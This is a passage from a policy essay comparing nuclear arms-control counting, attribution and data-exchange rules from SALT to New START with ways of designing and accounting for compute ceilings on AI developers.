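The final treaty limited ballistic-missile warheads to 4,900 and dropped the sub-limit of 3,300. It kept the narrower limits of 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ones. The heavy-ICBM limit came from allowing 154 missiles with ten warheads each, and Akhromeyev described it as a step to meet American concerns. The United States had no heavy or mobile ICBMs in service, so both limits mainly affected Soviet forces.

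START I also reserved some room for bombers. Its total was 6,000 warheads, but ballistic missiles could account for only 4,900. A country could use the remaining 1,100 only for bombers, even if it had few of them.

START II went much further. Article I of Interkomitet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* would have required each country to reduce to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads by 2003, or to any lower number it chose. It would also have banned multiple-warhead ICBMs and heavy ICBMs, and capped warheads on SLBMs at 1,750. The United States accepted a sub-limit on its submarines, which it had refused to do in 1987, in a treaty that would have abolished the land-based missiles it feared most. That looks like a trade, but the treaty never took effect and Russia kept its multiple-warhead ICBMs.

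### New START leaves the mix to each side

New START dropped the sub-limits. Article II(2) lets each party decide how to make up and organise its own forces (NTI, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*).

The two countries used this freedom differently. In September 2022, in the last full exchange of figures before Russia suspended its participation, the United States declared 1,420 warheads on 659 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,549 on 540. The United States averaged about 2.2 warheads per delivery vehicle and Russia about 2.9. Russia had almost reached the warhead limit but had deployed only 77 percent of the 700 delivery vehicles it was allowed.

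The United States had planned its force around 400 deployed ICBMs, 240 SLBMs and 60 bombers. Each ICBM carried a single warhead, so about two-thirds of the declared American warheads were on submarines. Russia had about 300 ICBMs, many with several warheads and many on mobile launchers. START II would have banned the multiple-warhead missiles and START I had limited the mobile ones, but New START counted both in the same total as everything else.

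The next table shows how much of each treaty's total a country could have put on land-based missiles with several warheads.

| Treaty | Overall limit | Maximum on multiple-warhead ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 2,250 delivery vehicles | 820 missiles |
| START I | 6,000 warheads | 4,900 warheads, with at most 1,540 on heavy missiles and 1,100 on mobile ones |
| START II | 3,500 warheads | None |
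| New START | 1,550 warheads | 1,550 warheads |

Under New START, either country could have put its entire allowance on 155 heavy missiles with ten warheads each, one more than the 154 START I allowed. Neither came close to building such a force, which would have been extremely vulnerable. New START's lower warhead total also left an attacker with fewer warheads to use against silos. The United States could accept an unrestricted mix partly because most of its own warheads were at sea.

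The treaty let each country choose its mix of weapons but restricted where it could keep them. Article IV allowed deployed ICBM launchers only at ICBM bases, deployed bombers only at air bases, and SLBM launchers only on ballistic missile submarines. Neither country could base these weapons abroad. The parties also had to report changes to a shared database. These rules addressed the objection in Smith's study, because inspectors could compare a new weapon with the declared list and check whether an old one was gone.

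### Twelve training runs under a yearly ceiling

Compute limits involve the same choice between a total and a sub-limit. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a developer could split its work into twelve legal runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and use 1.08 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total.

A yearly ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would stop the developer before it finished the twelfth run. But that ceiling alone would let the developer spend all of it on one run, ten times as large as the threshold allowed. If the largest runs are the most dangerous, this is like putting every warhead on heavy missiles. A government could combine the two rules, with a yearly ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and a sub-limit of 10²⁶ for each run.

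| A developer's plan for the year | Limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run | Ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP per year | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve runs of 9 × 10²⁵ | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| One run of 10²⁷ | Illegal | Legal | Illegal |
| Eleven runs of 9 × 10²⁵ | Legal | Legal | Legal |

The sub-limit brings back the problem of deciding what counts as one run. If the developer starts each of its eleven runs from the weights the previous one produced, it ends up with a model trained on 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is legal unless the rules add those runs together. The yearly ceiling at least limits this practice, which the developer could otherwise continue for as long as it had chips.

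A government could also nest several limits, as SALT II did. It might cap a developer's total at 10²⁷ FLOP, training and research at 4 × 10²⁶ of that, and any single run at 10²⁶. The developer could use less for training and more for customers, but could not exceed the training limit by serving customers less. Satellites can distinguish a silo from a submarine, but the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon, so each additional sub-limit needs its own evidence about what the chips were doing.

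Akhromeyev's complaint would probably also come up again. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run applies equally to everyone on paper, but it constrains only countries with enough chips to exceed it. A country that is behind in large training runs but good at getting results from smaller ones would have a strong incentive to propose it.

### How high to set a compute ceiling

A compute ceiling could follow SALT I, which mostly froze what each side had or was building, or later agreements, which set equal totals. Suppose country A has chips equivalent to 10 million H100s and country B has 2 million. B might refuse a freeze because it would preserve A's fivefold lead. An equal ceiling of 10 million would let B grow fivefold without requiring cuts from A, while one of 2 million would require A to give up 80 percent of its chips.

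Equal totals were easier for the United States and the Soviet Union because their forces were similar in size. In 1979 the Soviet total was about 10 percent larger than the American one. Freedom to mix helps when two parties have similar totals made up of different things, but it doesn't reduce the difference when one total is five times the other.

A freeze also encourages parties to exaggerate what they have. SALT I counted submarines under construction, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to claim 48. A compute agreement that counted unfinished data centres would give developers a similar reason to announce large projects before the cut-off date. Counting only working chips would avoid this but penalise a company whose new data centre was due to open a month after that date.

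START I lowered its limits in stages. According to the text published by the State Department, each country could have at most 9,150 warheads after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. Separate limits on delivery vehicles and ballistic-missile warheads fell on the same dates. This schedule gave the two countries time to dismantle weapons and check each other's progress before deeper cuts.

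A compute ceiling might have to fall much faster than START I's warhead limit, which dropped by 34 percent between the treaty's third and seventh years. To offset a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years. Governments would struggle to agree on such cuts in advance, especially as nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve.

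### Rules for the whole company

Some proposals for domestic regulation are based on a company's overall activity, which is a step towards an aggregate ceiling. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments should regulate large AI developers instead of individual models. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper says that a legislature could instead base the threshold on spending on compute, or on a combination of the two.

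Their figure is a trigger for regulation, so a company that spends $1.1 billion comes under the rules but may go on to spend $10 billion. The trigger still solves part of the splitting problem. The law adds up all of a company's spending, so the company can't escape the rules by dividing its work into small runs.

A ceiling on everything a company's chips do would avoid some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to per-run thresholds, because all computation would count. They ask whether training compute should include the generation of artificial data, and whether to count computation twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. They also note that industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, compared with about 1 percent when regulators first proposed thresholds. These objections would still apply if the ceiling covered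 only training.

Spending is easier to audit than FLOP, but the amount of compute a dollar buys changes. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its rated speed. A company that spent $1 billion on these chips would get 500 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the price halved, the same spending would buy twice as much. A fixed spending cap would loosen as chips became cheaper, and a company doing the same amount of computation might no longer spend enough to reach a fixed spending trigger.

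The AI Futures Project's proposal restricts how developers divide their compute but does not limit the total. Its example shares are 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Under these shares, the developer with 200,000 chips would keep 5 percent of its compute, or 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, for improving capabilities. If the developer's compute grew eightfold, that 5 percent would be 10²⁷ FLOP a year, equal to the entire yearly ceiling in the earlier example.

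START I similarly reserved space for bombers, but a country could leave that space empty. Under the AI Futures Project's scheme, a developer must use the required shares of its compute for customers and safety research. If the customer share were 100 percent, any compute not serving customers would have to sit idle, and the rule would amount to a pause in training.

The group recognises that developers could use the protected categories to improve their models. For example, an outside customer might use a developer's model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer. The proposal therefore bars developers from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customer use. For safety research, the main safeguard is a requirement to publish. A company that used its safety research share to improve capabilities would have to pay for the work and then give the results to its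 competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as keeping details of a model's design secret.

Some leakage would remain. The group assumes in its estimates that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the company's compute, doubling the effective share for capabilities to 10 percent. It suggests starting with a safety requirement of only 5 percent, which would be tolerable even if companies spent all of that compute on capabilities, and raising the requirement once the rules seem to work. The government would also measure what new models could do and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

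## Writing the attribution rules

A ceiling on warheads is of little use until both governments agree how many warheads each missile and bomber adds to the total. No country has let a rival open every missile it owns and look inside, so the treaties relied on counting rules, agreed texts that determine which items count and as how many. Several of these rules used attribution, which assigns an item an agreed number without measuring what it carries. A missile attributed eight warheads adds eight to the total even if its owner has removed seven of them.

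The choice of counting rule can more than double the total. In early 2009 the United States had 5,576 strategic warheads under START I's rules but, according to NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty*, about 2,200 under its own definition for the Moscow Treaty.

### SALT II counted by type

SALT II limited the number of missiles with MIRVs, so each side had to work out which of the other's missiles had them without sending inspectors. Flight tests were easier to observe than the warheads on a missile in its silo were to count, so SALT II based its rule on the tests.

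In the text published by the American Presidency Project, a missile counts as a multiple-warhead missile if its type has been "flight-tested with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles", even if the owner has also tested that type with one warhead. Likewise, once a country has developed and tested one launcher for a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counts as a multiple-warhead launcher, except those used only for testing and training.

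This was easy to verify, because satellites could count the launchers and other sensors could track the tests. But it overcounted multiple-warhead missiles for any country that put one warhead on some missiles of a type and several on others. The treaty lists three American and four Soviet types of multiple-warhead missile. The Soviet Union had also tested all four of its types with a single warhead, while the treaty lists no such tests for the American types. A Soviet RS-20 with one large warhead therefore counted toward the limit of 820 multiple-warhead ICBMs, just as one with ten warheads did.

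The negotiators named two Soviet missile areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, and counted every ICBM launcher there as a launcher for multiple-warhead missiles, whatever was in it. To avoid doubt about what later launchers held, they required any country that built or substantially changed a launcher for multiple-warhead missiles to make it look different from other launchers on the outside.

A type rule determines only whether a missile counts as a multiple-warhead missile, so SALT II also limited how many warheads each missile could carry. Neither country could load an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. Each country could introduce one new type of ICBM, which could carry at most ten, and submarine missiles could carry at most fourteen. These limits did little to restrain the total, since a country could in principle have put ten warheads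 on each of its 820 multiple-warhead ICBMs, or 8,200 in all.

### START I gave each type a number

START I limited warheads but still counted them by type. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the American government's official commentary, describes a warhead under the treaty as a "unit of account" rather than a physical object. The physical objects on a missile were reentry vehicles, and their number could differ from the number of warheads counted for that missile.

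Each side multiplied the launchers it counted by the number of warheads assigned to their type, assuming that every working launcher contained a missile. For existing missiles, Article III used "the number specified in the Memorandum of Understanding", a database attached to the treaty. The two governments had settled nearly all of these numbers at the Washington summit in December 1987, more than three years before they signed the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, most were the largest number of warheads the owner had tested on that type of missile.

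New types needed a formula, and the obvious one was again the largest number tested. A country might get around it by testing a big missile with only two reentry vehicles and later deploying it with eight. The negotiators closed off two versions of this trick. If the bus went through the motions of releasing a reentry vehicle during a test without letting one go, the treaty counted it as a release. They also set a minimum based on how much the missile could lift, usually called the 40 percent rule:

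minimum warheads = 0.40 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

The official commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, enough for 4.4 such vehicles, so the missile counts as at least four warheads, even if its owner has tested it with two. Reentry vehicles make up roughly half the throw-weight of modern missiles, and the bus, its fuel and its guidance equipment make up most of the rest. Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent because some of their designs were less efficient and might otherwise have been counted as carrying too many warheads.

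Fixed numbers made verification easier, because inspectors did not have to establish the exact load of every missile. But a country got no automatic credit for removing warheads. It could lower a missile type's number only through a procedure called downloading, which could take no more than 1,250 warheads off its total at any one time. It had to treat all missiles of that type at a base alike and, for the larger reductions, destroy the platforms that had held the extra reentry vehicles. The Soviet Union had already cut its SS-N-18 submarine missile from seven warheads to three and said it had destroyed the old platforms. Under the treaty, each SS-N-18 counted as three warheads, but the four removed from each missile counted toward the Soviet Union's 1,250 limit on downloading.

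Under START I, an empty silo counted as if it still held a missile and its warheads until its owner destroyed the silo. The United States removed its Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos by 2005 and Minuteman IIIs from another 50 by 2008, but all 100 silos continued to count as loaded.

### The discount for bombers

The rules counted bombers as carrying far fewer warheads than they could. In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, the number depended on the aircraft's equipment and on which country owned it.

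| Bomber under START I | Counted as | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| American, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, first 150 | 10 | 20 |
| Soviet, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, first 180 | 8 | 16 |
| Either country's, above those numbers | The most cruise missiles that any bomber of that type and variant was equipped to carry | 20 or 16 |
| Either country's, with only bombs or short-range missiles | 1 | 16 or more |

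The usual argument for a discount is that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack, because they take hours to reach their targets and can turn back. Soviet negotiators worried that the discount left too many cruise missiles uncounted. The higher count above 150 bombers was a concession to them, and it raised the US total. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had 1,968 attributed warheads on B-52s with cruise missiles in September 1990, which is what 150 aircraft at ten each and 39 at twelve each would give.

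The discount favoured the United States at the start, although the maximum discounts were nearly equal. The United States could leave up to 1,500 cruise missiles uncounted (150 bombers with ten extra each) and the Soviet Union 1,440 (180 with eight extra each). But a country benefits from the discount only if it has the bombers. In 1990 American bombers accounted for 2,353 attributed warheads and Soviet bombers for 855. At eight warheads each, the Soviet Union could have had at most 106 bombers with cruise missiles, far fewer than the 180 eligible for the discount.

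### The Moscow Treaty left each side to count for itself

In 2001 President Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, whatever Russia did. President Putin wanted a binding treaty with definitions and counting rules. The resulting treaty was binding but left out the definitions and counting rules, and the Arms Control Association says it was fewer than 500 words long, compared with several hundred pages for START I.

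Article I of the *SORT Moscow Treaty* obliges each country to "reduce and limit strategic nuclear warheads, as stated by the President" of that country. In practice, this meant the two sides counted different things. The United States counted the warheads on its missiles, plus the bombs and cruise missiles stored at its bomber bases. Russia left out all its bomber weapons because none were on the aircraft.

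The American government had rejected any rule requiring it to destroy the missiles, bombers and warheads it took out of service. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* explains that the government wanted to make cuts at its own pace and to be able to put warheads back. START I's rules would have left most of those cuts uncounted, since a Trident missile with four warheads still counted as eight. The lack of a common rule therefore suited the United States, which was removing warheads while keeping the missiles.

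The American definition also made it possible to reduce the total by moving weapons from one bunker to another. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2010 that over the previous five years the United States had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from bomber bases to central storage, where they no longer counted toward the total.

The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own. The two sides relied on START I's inspections, which were designed to check attributed numbers and could not confirm how many warheads either side had actually deployed. START I expired in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. Each country had to report its total only once, on 31 December 2012, and New START replaced the treaty in 2011, before that report was due.

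### New START counted missiles as loaded and bombers as one

New START used different counting rules for missiles and bombers. For missiles, Article III, in the text published by NTI, counts "the number of reentry vehicles emplaced on deployed ICBMs and on deployed SLBMs". Two identical missiles can therefore have different numbers, and their owner can change either number while the treaty is in force. For bombers, the next line reads, "One nuclear warhead shall be counted for each deployed heavy bomber."

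The rule for missiles gave the United States credit for the warheads it had removed. Kristensen believed that Russia's missiles were loaded almost to capacity, so Russia would have gained less from the rule. Counting the warheads actually on each missile made the treaty harder to verify, because inspectors had to visit bases and compare a few missiles with the declared figures.

That method did not work for bombers. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, the Congressional Research Service explains, so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would always have found none. The negotiators therefore chose an arbitrary number to count for each bomber. According to American officials whom Kristensen cites, the United States had wanted to count the real bomber weapons, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. If that account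 is right, attribution replaced an inspection that Russia would not accept.

### Did the bomber rule make the cuts look larger?

The White House announced that New START's limit of 1,550 warheads was 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200. Critics with very different views of the treaty objected to this comparison. Kristensen supported ratification but called the bomber rule "fake". He estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed warheads, which the new rule would count as 1,650, and that Russia had about 2,600, which it would count as 1,740. By his estimates, the rule change alone lowered the two countries' combined count by about 1,310 warheads.

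With Kristensen's figures, the cut can also be measured under a single counting rule. The United States had to go from 1,650 counted warheads to 1,550, a cut of about 6 percent, and Russia had to go from 1,740 to 1,550, a cut of about 11 percent. On these estimates, most of the advertised 30 percent came from the gap between the earlier limit and the countries' actual forces, and from the change in how bombers were counted.

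Christopher Ford (2010), in *The "New START" Agreement*, made a similar calculation for the American side. The United States had 44 B-52s that could each carry 20 nuclear weapons and 16 B-2s that could each carry 16. Together they could carry 1,136 weapons, but the treaty would count them as 60. Even with only one warhead on every missile, the United States could deploy 1,922 weapons. Ford added that the new limit was just 8.8 percent below the Moscow Treaty's lower figure of 1,700.

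The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010) noted that New START had dropped START I's limits of 20 and 16 cruise missiles per bomber, so the treaty allowed either country to build aircraft that carried many more. It cited a Russian news agency's estimate that Russia could keep 2,100 warheads. It also raised the possibility of a bomber that carried ICBMs with several warheads each and still counted as one warhead.

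The Obama administration gave the traditional reply that bombers are slow, can turn back and are not suited to a first strike. A bomber with no weapons on board takes even longer to use, because crews have to load it first. Ford accepted much of this and wrote that "the sky wouldn't fall" if both sides filled their bombers.

The reply gives a good reason to count a bomber weapon as less dangerous than a missile warhead, but it does not explain why each bomber should count as one warhead. START I's negotiators also knew that bombers were slow, and they counted each aircraft with cruise missiles as eight or ten. Kristensen asked why New START did not use ten again, or twelve, which he gave as a medium load. Either number would have been just as easy to verify, since inspectors would only have had to count aircraft. The reply also does not justify the claim of a 30 percent cut.

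Because New START had no sub-limits, a country could use the room the discount left under the warhead limit to deploy more missile warheads, which reach their targets in about half an hour. The administration defended the discount by pointing out that bombers are slow, but the discount could allow more of the fastest weapons.

### One force under three rules

A hypothetical force, loosely similar to the American one, shows how much the count depends on the attribution rule. It has 400 land-based missiles, each carrying one warhead with room for three, 240 submarine missiles, each carrying four with room for eight, and 50 bombers that can each carry 20 weapons.

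| Part of the force | New START | START I-style attribution | Full loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 land-based missiles | 400 × 1 = 400 | 400 × 3 = 1,200 | 400 × 3 = 1,200 |
| 240 submarine missiles | 240 × 4 = 960 | 240 × 8 = 1,920 | 240 × 8 = 1,920 |
| 50 bombers | 50 × 1 = 50 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 |
| Total | 1,410 | 3,620 | 4,120 |

The owner is well below New START's limit of 1,550 warheads. Under START I-style rules, the same force counts as more than twice that many. Bombers account for less than 4 percent of the New START total but 24 percent of the warheads the force could carry.

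The middle column relies on assumptions about START I, and the values for missiles are realistic. START I's articles give no number for each missile, but the American totals for 1990 are consistent with counting three warheads for each of 500 Minuteman IIIs. The table's 1,920 matches the total that the United States declared for its Trident II submarine missiles in July 1997, when each counted as eight. The value of ten for bombers applies only to American aircraft with long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Soviet bombers with the same kind of missile would count as eight each, making the total 3,520, and bombers carrying only bombs would count as one each, making it 3,170.

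Downloading would also reduce the figure. If the 400 land-based missiles were Minuteman IIIs, the owner could have lowered the number of warheads attributed to each from three to one by replacing the platforms, cutting the total by 800 warheads to 2,820. It could not also have received full credit for the 960 empty places on the submarine missiles, because START I allowed credit for no more than 500 warheads on missiles other than the Minuteman III.

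The Moscow Treaty gives no single warhead count for this force. By Russia's definition, it has 1,360 warheads, all on missiles. The American definition adds any weapons stored in bunkers at the bomber bases, which would bring the total to 2,360 if the bunkers held one full load for every aircraft. SALT II would have counted 640 multiple-warhead missiles rather than individual warheads, even though 400 of those missiles carry only one warhead.

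### Counting a chip at full capacity or by its use

Suppose a developer has a yearly ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and uses chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Each chip can perform at most about 3.15 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The number of chips the developer may own depends on which part of that capacity counts toward the ceiling.

| Rule | What one chip adds to the yearly total | Chips allowed | Computation if they run at 40% |
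|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity | 3.15 × 10²² FLOP | about 32,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Agreed utilisation of 40% | 1.26 × 10²² FLOP | about 79,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Measured use | Whatever the records show | No fixed number (about 79,000 at 40%) | Up to 10²⁷ FLOP |

Counting every chip as if it ran at full capacity resembles the way START I counted missiles. Inspectors only have to count chips, but a developer whose chips run at an average of 40 percent of capacity cannot use 60 percent of its allowance.

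An agreed utilisation of 40 percent is equally easy to check and more generous to the developer, but it can undercount the compute actually used. If the developer raises utilisation to 60 percent, its 79,000 chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, which is 50 percent above the ceiling but breaks no rule. New START's counting rule for bombers had the same problem in a more extreme form.

A regulator could follow START I's approach to new missiles and count each type of chip at the highest utilisation the developer has achieved on it. If that were 45 percent, the ceiling would allow about 71,000 chips. The developer would then have a reason to hide its best result or avoid demonstrating it. START I needed the 40 percent rule because it created a similar incentive. For chips, a similar minimum might be 30 percent of rated speed, whatever the developer reported.

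Counting measured use gives the most accurate total and restricts an honest developer the least. The developer with 200,000 chips in the earlier example could keep all of them and comply by running them at an average of 16 percent of capacity. But if it falsified its records, it could do more than six times the computation it was allowed.

A type rule like SALT II's would suit a ceiling that covers only training. If a developer had trained on any cluster of a given design, every cluster of that design would count as training capacity. A company with 30,000 chips in training clusters and 70,000 in clusters of the same design that serve customers would have to count all 100,000. To avoid this, it could build the customer clusters differently, perhaps with connections too slow for training. But slow connections may not reliably rule out training, since INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet.

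Developers would probably also ask for a version of the bomber discount. They could argue that chips serving customers are less dangerous than chips training new models and should count at a tenth of their capacity. A developer with 20,000 training chips and 100,000 customer chips would then have a counted total of 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just below the ceiling, although its chips could perform four times as much in a year, 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The case for a discount is weaker here than it was for bombers, because a bomber is always slow, while a developer can move a chip from serving customers to training by changing its software.

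### Which computation belongs in the count

A rule based on measured use also has to define what the developer must measure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven accounting principles for thresholds on single models. Most of the questions they address would also come up under a yearly ceiling.

The main principle is that a developer should count all the computation it spends on a project, including work that did not end up in the finished model. Developers often train several versions and keep the best one, and the discarded runs count. So does recomputation, in which chips repeat earlier calculations because they lacked the memory to store the results. Multiplications by zero also count, since the hardware performs them even though they don't affect the answer.

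A developer should also count the compute used to train a teacher model, a stronger model whose answers the developer uses to train another. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher used to improve V3.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published narrower guidelines in 2024. It recommended counting only the end-to-end training run and leaving out recomputation and discarded versions. Casper and colleagues consider this a loophole, because a developer could move much of its work into categories that don't count.

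| Work on the project | FLOP | Final run only | Casper and colleagues | Everything the developer's chips did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 10 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputation during that run | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three discarded runs | 6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher model | 15 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests done only for safety | 1 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes |
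| Free model from another developer | 5 × 10²⁵ | No | No | No |
| Total | | 10 × 10²⁵ | 33 × 10²⁵ | 34 × 10²⁵ |

Two of the principles create exemptions. The first exempts models and data that other people have released for free, because anyone can use them and a developer often cannot find out how much computation went into them. Casper and colleagues note that a developer could exploit this by publishing its own half-trained model and then continuing to train it. They suggest that regulators might still count the computation behind anything the developer released in the six months before the project began.

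The other exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Without it, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to test less. But much safety work also makes models more useful, so the developer would have to justify each exemption in writing to an auditor. START I let a country exempt bombers with only non-nuclear weapons if they could be told apart from nuclear ones, but a safety test and a capabilities experiment may look the same to anyone who sees only the chips.

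The remaining principles allow developers to use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for example when they pay to use another company's model, but require them to itemise their reports and explain each estimate. Regulators should update the standards regularly. They should also set separate thresholds for cost and computation, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. For example, replacing human-written data with model-generated data saves money but uses much more computation. START I similarly set separate limits on warheads and throw-weight.

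Even a yearly ceiling on everything a company's chips do would need a rule against counting the same work twice. Suppose company A pays company B to generate training data on B's chips. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, A counts that computation because it bought it. Under a ceiling based on ownership, B counts it because it did the work. If both count it, the combined total is too high, and if each leaves it to the other, nobody counts it. The same problem arose under START I when a crew took a missile out of its silo for repair, because the missile could have counted as both deployed and spare. The treaty treated it as still in its silo, as long as it stayed at the same base and no other missile took its place.

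## Exchanging data so that the total can be checked

Counting rules are useful only if each side knows what the other has counted. SALT I left it to the intelligence agencies to find this out. The agreement contained no number for Soviet ICBM launchers, and the usual figure of about 1,618 is an American estimate.

### The first Soviet figures

For SALT II, the Soviet Union formally declared the size of its strategic forces for the first time. Soviet negotiators had long resisted because their government treated such numbers as military secrets. When they handed the figures over, the head of their delegation, Vladimir Semenov, reportedly said that this had undone four hundred years of Russian history.

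The data base was a table with ten categories. The two governments agreed on the numbers for 1 November 1978. When they signed the treaty on 18 June 1979, each declared updated figures for its own forces. In those seven months the Soviet total of ICBM launchers stayed at 1,398, but the number equipped for multiple-warhead missiles rose from 576 to 608. The number of submarine launchers equipped for multiple-warhead missiles rose from 128 to 144, which is one more submarine with 16 tubes. An agreed statement quoted in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement* provided for maintaining the data base at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that dealt with questions about the treaty.

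The table gave no locations. If American analysts had counted 1,400 Soviet silos, they would have known that their figure differed from the Soviet one, but not whether they had miscounted or the Soviet Union had left out two silos, or which two those were.

### New START's list of items

New START replaced the table of totals with a list of individual weapons and the places that held them. *New START ABA*, the American government's official commentary, explains that each country had 45 days after the treaty took effect to hand over its first full set of data, and then had to update the whole database every six months. A country could receive the other's data without agreeing with it, whereas in SALT II the two sides had signed a common set of numbers.

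The database listed missiles, launchers and warheads by base. It also gave the coordinates of each silo to the nearest minute, which is accurate to about a kilometre. The two countries exchanged photographs and site diagrams, and listed which facilities inspectors could and could not visit. A closed base stayed on the list as a former facility, and inspectors could still visit to check that nobody was using it.

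Some entries needed special rules. A bomber visiting another base was listed at both bases but counted toward the limits only at its home base. A submarine in a shipyard for overhaul stayed on the list at its home port. The negotiators accepted this inaccuracy because they wanted to keep inspectors out of shipyards, where neither side could adequately protect sensitive equipment, and because satellites could generally track submarines.

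Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, a combination of letters and numbers that its owner applied and could not reuse. START I had required identifiers only on ICBMs for mobile launchers, presumably because satellites can count silos but easily lose track of a missile on a truck. Those identifiers were production numbers or copies of them, according to the US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. New START extended the requirement to the whole force, including spare missiles. It did not limit the number of spares, and the Arms Control Association explains that the identifiers were meant to reduce concern about hidden stocks.

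### One missile's paper trail

Between the six-monthly updates, each country had to notify the other of individual changes, normally within five days. The table follows an imaginary Russian solid-fuel ICBM from the factory at Votkinsk.

| Event | When Russia had to notify the United States | What changed in the database |
|---|---|---|
| The missile leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before | Russia has one more non-deployed missile, with a new identifier |
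| It arrives at a storage site | Within five days | The missile has a new location |
| A crew loads it into an empty silo | Within five days | The missile and the silo both become deployed |
| The crew fits three reentry vehicles | At the next six-monthly update | The base has three more warheads |
| The crew removes the missile and sends it for repair | Within five days of each change | The missile and the silo become non-deployed, and the missile's location changes |
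| Russia launches the missile in a test | Before the launch, and within five days after it | The missile leaves the database |

The 48 hours' notice gave the United States time to point a satellite at the factory gate. After that, the missile could spend no more than 30 days travelling between any two facilities, so its owner could not keep it permanently "in transit".

Warheads were the exception to the five-day rule. A country could change the number of warheads on its missiles in March and not report the change until the next update in September. The database also gave only the number of warheads at each base. Inspectors learned the number on a particular missile when they arrived at the base and its officers briefed them.

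The notifications followed standard forms. Each had a serial number, and the numbering restarted every year, so the receiving side would notice if one was missing. The form for a change in data asked for the type of weapon, its identifier, the place and date, the change in number and the new total at that location. If the previous total plus the change did not equal the new total, the receiving side could ask for clarification without sending inspectors.

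The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, or between five and six a day.

### New types and flight tests

An identifier distinguishes one missile from another, but inspectors also need to recognise each missile's type. When the first prototype of a new type arrived at a declared facility, its owner had to report its identifier, length and diameter. The prototype counted as a new type after its twentieth flight test or 30 days before deployment, unless the owner declared it sooner. The owner then had to supply further details, such as the missile's weight and number of stages, and exhibit it so that the other side's inspectors could measure it. Russia exhibited Avangard, a manoeuvring glide vehicle carried on a missile, to American inspectors in November 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service.

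New START also provided for exchanges of telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts about itself during a test flight. Under START I, the two sides had shared almost all of it, because that treaty limited throw-weight and used flight tests to decide how many warheads to count for some missiles. New START had neither rule, so its ceilings could be checked without telemetry. Each country still shared recordings from up to five tests a year, mainly for openness.

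A recording is useful only if the other side can read it, so the receiving country had 180 days to complain that a recording was incomplete or of poor quality. The country that made it had 60 days to reply. Either country could ask to acquire the other's playback equipment and have its own staff trained to use it.

### What the public could see

Most of this information stayed between the two governments. In the treaty text published by NTI, Article VII let either government publish the three totals that the treaty limited. Each could also release data about its own forces, but needed the other's agreement to release most of what it had received. Identifiers, coordinates and site diagrams had to stay secret unless both agreed otherwise. START I had similar restrictions. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists notifications of identifier data as non-releasable, along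 with reports that a weapon had been lost in an accident or damaged beyond repair.

For September 2022, the public record was therefore very short:

| Published total | United States | Russia | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 659 | 540 | 700 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,420 | 1,549 | 1,550 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 800 |

The public could see that both countries claimed to be within the limits, but had no practical way to check this. The American government could check Russia's figures because it also had the list they were based on.

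### Why a list is easier to disprove than a total

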